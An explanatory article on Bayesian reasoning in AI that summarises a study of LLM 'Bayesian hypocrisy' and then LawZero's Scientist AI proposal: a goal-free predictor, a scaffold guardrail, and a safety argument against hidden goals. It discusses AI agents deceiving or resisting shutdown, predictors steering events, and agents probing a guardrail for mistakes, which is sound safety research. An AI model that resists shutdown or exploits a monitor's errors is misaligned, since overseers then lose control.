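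In 2019, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji found that people used base rates in this way and condemned others who did the same. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiments with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the main test, a man and a woman were a pilot and a flight attendant, and each model estimated which of them was the pilot. It then revised its estimate after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. Both models initially rated the man as more likely to be the pilot, and both updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

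After some unrelated questions, the models rated "Person X", who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had performed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, people's median ratings of Person X's fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence were 3 or 4. GPT-4o's were all 2 and Claude's were all 1. In a pilot study where the models divided imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who said this and 15 cents to one who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave both about the same amount.

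The evidence of hypocrisy is weaker than these ratings suggest. In a separate experiment by Vitali and Banaji, the models nearly always answered that no nurses perform surgery. If that were true, a man and a woman who had both performed surgery would both be doctors, and Person X would be wrong. In another pilot study, both models always said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors, as did 93% of people. The models' low ratings for accuracy are therefore consistent with their other answers. Their ratings for fairness are harder to defend, because the models had used gender as evidence when they judged who was the pilot. The 2019 study also included a version about giving CPR, which both nurses and doctors do. That version would test the models better, because knowing that someone had given CPR would leave open whether they were a doctor, and gender would still affect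 the answer.

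## Proposals to build safe AI from a Bayesian predictor

Accurate credences can serve any goal, so it may be possible to build a system that has them but has no goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, as a weather model estimates the chance of rain, and would not try to bring about any outcome.

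They worry that AI agents may deceive people or resist being switched off to pursue their goals, and that a model trained on human text may pick up human drives. They suggest three uses for a predictor without goals: helping scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop safe AI from a Bayesian predictor. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* accepts that the predictor would not have good values. It could estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle, but would not be guided by that principle.

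### The 2026 design

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in detail. It has four steps.

**Recording claims as claims.** A language model learns to continue text, so it learns to repeat common falsehoods as well as facts. Scientist AI would treat only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts. Its training data would record everything else as a statement someone made, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s². The data would record only that the society stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Whether the claim is true would be a hidden variable, like the woman's cancer in the screening example, and the predictor would give the claim a probability based on how well it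 helps explain all the records.

The predictor is trained towards a posterior, which is obtained by conditioning a prior on a fixed set of records. The prior covers causal models, which describe how some things in the world affect others, and it favours short descriptions. Training can use any penalty that is zero only when all the predictor's answers match the posterior.

The predictor can give a probability directly, or it can use a second network, the Explainer, to generate hidden statements that might bear on the question. Suppose a company claims that its drug lowers blood pressure, and a user asks whether an independent trial will confirm this. The Explainer generates the statement "the drug works", and the predictor gives it a probability of 70%. The predictor also gives the trial an 80% chance of success if the drug works and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so the answer is 0.7 × 0.8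 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. In practice, the system would average over several sets of generated statements, which users could inspect.

**Blocking dangerous answers.** Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, controls whether an answer is released. It first uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a given harm with and without the answer's release. The designers define the harm and limit how much an answer may raise the log-odds of that harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would make at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the release would raise the natural log-odds by 3.75. A limit of 0.1 would allow a rise only from 1% to about 1.1%.

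### Going by the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

The predictor's harm estimate is an average over hypotheses, so it can be low even when one plausible hypothesis predicts disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a more cautious rule, which is to use the highest harm estimate from any of the hypotheses being considered. If one of those hypotheses is right, this rule won't underestimate the danger, even if no one knows which one it is.

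The rule has to ignore far-fetched theories, or it would forbid nearly everything. It therefore ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and adds up the probabilities from the top. It keeps a hypothesis only if its own probability is at least a chosen fraction of the running total. Suppose a company wants to release a new chemical:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance of harm | Share of running total |
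|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60% | 1% | 100% |
| Mild irritant | 25% | 2% | 29% |
| Toxic in high doses | 10% | 40% | 10.5% |
| Toxic in any dose | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The average chance of harm is 9.6%. If the fraction is 20%, the rule keeps the first two hypotheses and gives an upper limit of 2% on the chance of harm, which is less cautious than the average. The limit rises to 40% if the fraction is 8%, and to 90% if it is 4%.

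Bengio and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the limit if the fraction is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis. If the four hypotheses started out equally likely, 99% confidence requires a fraction below 0.25%. With a million equally likely hypotheses, it requires a fraction below one in 100 million, so almost any hypothesis that predicts harm could block an action. The proof also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list.

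They tested the rule in a simulated game with ten levers, in which the machine explodes if a reward is too high. A small fraction blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions but also little reward. A large fraction blocked few pulls and led to frequent explosions. Fractions in between did about as well as averaging over the hypotheses. Limiting the excess caution remains an open problem, though demonstrations of harmless behaviour might help. The 2026 guardrail averages over the hypotheses instead, and its caution comes from a low limit.

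### The argument that a dangerous predictor is unlikely

An accurate predictor could still have a hidden goal, or acquire one during training. The 2026 safety argument tries to show that this is very unlikely:

1. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its deployed answers.
2. Causing serious harm despite the guardrail would take many errors that fit together.
3. Predictors with such a pattern of errors are therefore rare, even among predictors with the same overall error.
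4. Since training doesn't reward the harm, it has no particular reason to pick out these rare predictors.

The first premise is meant to remove a predictor's incentive to make its own forecasts come true. In LawZero's example, a footballer who plays for Brazil can make an accurate prediction by saying that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor could learn to do something similar if developers rewarded it for the accuracy of its deployed forecasts. Scientist AI would therefore train only on records that already exist. Developers could not choose between versions by how their answers turned out in the world, and could use the results of deployment only as ordinary records when training a later version.

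The theorem combines the other premises:

chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm, under the exact posterior, by more than a set limit compared with never answering.

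The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly. To give a sense of scale, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be seriously harmed, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

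The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and they probably wouldn't be, because a network uses the same weights for every question. If 1% of predictors fail to learn that constant flattery can feed a delusion, those predictors might approve nearly all the harmful replies, which would make R about 1%. Bengio and colleagues agree that such a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, but expect it to be rare because it would tend to conflict with other evidence and so raise the training penalty. That is plausible for some misunderstandings, but it needs testing. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among many with similar training error. The search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not prove the claim.

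The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on the predictor, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not a guarantee.

### Hazards that the posterior misses

Suppose a new solvent resembles hundreds of harmless ones, and the exact posterior gives it a 0.1% chance of being poisonous. The guardrail may approve the solvent even if it is poisonous. The predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem, which measures danger by the posterior rather than by the actual outcome.

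Bengio and colleagues reply that a correct posterior is uncertain when there is little evidence, and that this uncertainty raises the estimated harm and makes the guardrail more cautious. The added caution helps with hazards that at least some plausible hypotheses predict. They treat whether the data reveal the important hazards as a separate question, which their theorem doesn't answer.

Small risks can also add up. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.09, they all stay under a limit of 0.1, but together they could raise its probability from 1% to 48%. In the lever game, even a guardrail that used the true hypothesis also allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per pull, since 25 pulls at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one. One proposed remedy is to limit the total risk and divide that limit among the answers, which requires knowing how the risks combine.

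### Predictions that change the world

A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, which may make the bank fail. The 2025 proposal was for the AI to make predictions as if it did not exist or could not affect anything. This removes any reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, but the forecasts may be wrong once people act on them.

In the 2026 design, the predictor treats the release of a forecast as an event that can affect the outcome. The released figure should match the probability the predictor gives after taking the release into account. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published figure is below 50%, and a 90% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both be accurate, so the scaffold has to choose between them by an explicit rule that people can check, such as picking the one that leads to less harm.

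Sometimes no forecast matches the chance of the event once the forecast is published. Suppose a town will strengthen its flood defences only if the published chance of a flood is at least 50%. The actual chance is 10% with stronger defences and 80% without them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could then release the figure with the smallest mismatch. If forecasts are in whole percentages, that figure is 49%, and the town does nothing. The guardrail would not block this forecast, because it compares publishing the forecast with publishing nothing, and the town does nothing in either case. The designers could add a rule that favours preventing the flood, but the system as a whole would then be steering events. The proposal allows this as long as the steering is in the scaffold, where people can see it.

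Steering by the predictor itself is harder to rule out. The 2026 paper gives a formal version of the first premise, based on symmetries between possible futures, and applies it to a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the number will move up, that becomes the true probability, so a predictor could steer the number towards any value and still be accurate. A predictor that obeys the symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

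### Whether training would find the posterior

Computing a posterior is intractable in general, and the posterior here covers every statement people might ask about. According to the 2025 proposal, more computing power should make the system both more accurate and safer, because training has a single best solution and more computation should bring the predictor closer to it. The 2026 guarantees of accuracy likewise apply only in the limit, and they assume that training converges on the posterior.

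Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can allow a margin for error and withhold answers when uncertainty is large, and that a poor approximation doesn't by itself give the predictor a goal. The second point seems right, but the safeguards work only if the predictor's uncertainty estimates are high when it is likely to be wrong. Today's best language models are already close to coherent on many questions without this training, but that doesn't show they are close to the right posterior. The small networks that nearly matched Bayes' rule had unlimited practice on simulated problems with known answers. Nobody can supply such practice for the world as a whole.

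The predictor might also learn the wrong meaning of "true". If it treated "X is true" as "experts accept X", it would fit most of the same records. The counterargument is that a real fact can explain both measurements and claims by many people in many languages, so it explains the data more simply. This argument may fail where experts share a mistake and there are few measurements to correct them. The 2026 paper treats the argument as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations.

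### Competing with agents

Companies want AI systems that can run experiments, write software and complete long tasks, and a system that only answers questions may lose out to agents that can. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold or a person can take the actions. The scaffold could search databases and run programs to improve an answer, as long as the results do not train the predictor to influence the world. The predictor could also check the actions of other companies' agents, so it would not have to replace them.

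Using the predictor as a guardrail for an agent weakens the safety argument, because the agent can look for the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and the errors are independent. An agent that tries 1,000 versions of a harmful action then has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The predictor's errors no longer need to fit together to cause harm, because the agent can make a plan that exploits whichever ones it finds. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, and the 2026 argument leaves out adversarial questions. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and other controls, which would reduce the reliance on a single predictor.

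### What exists in late 2026

The design is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what the program that sorts facts from claims must do, but it gives no finished algorithm and leaves experimental tests to future work. LawZero's website lists theoretical papers and an experiment on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI.

LawZero now has money and computing power to build a Bayesian predictor. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which will help pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership, according to Soltys (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Nvidia had donated computing resources in July. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.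 The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that a wholly new model, an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude, might come later.
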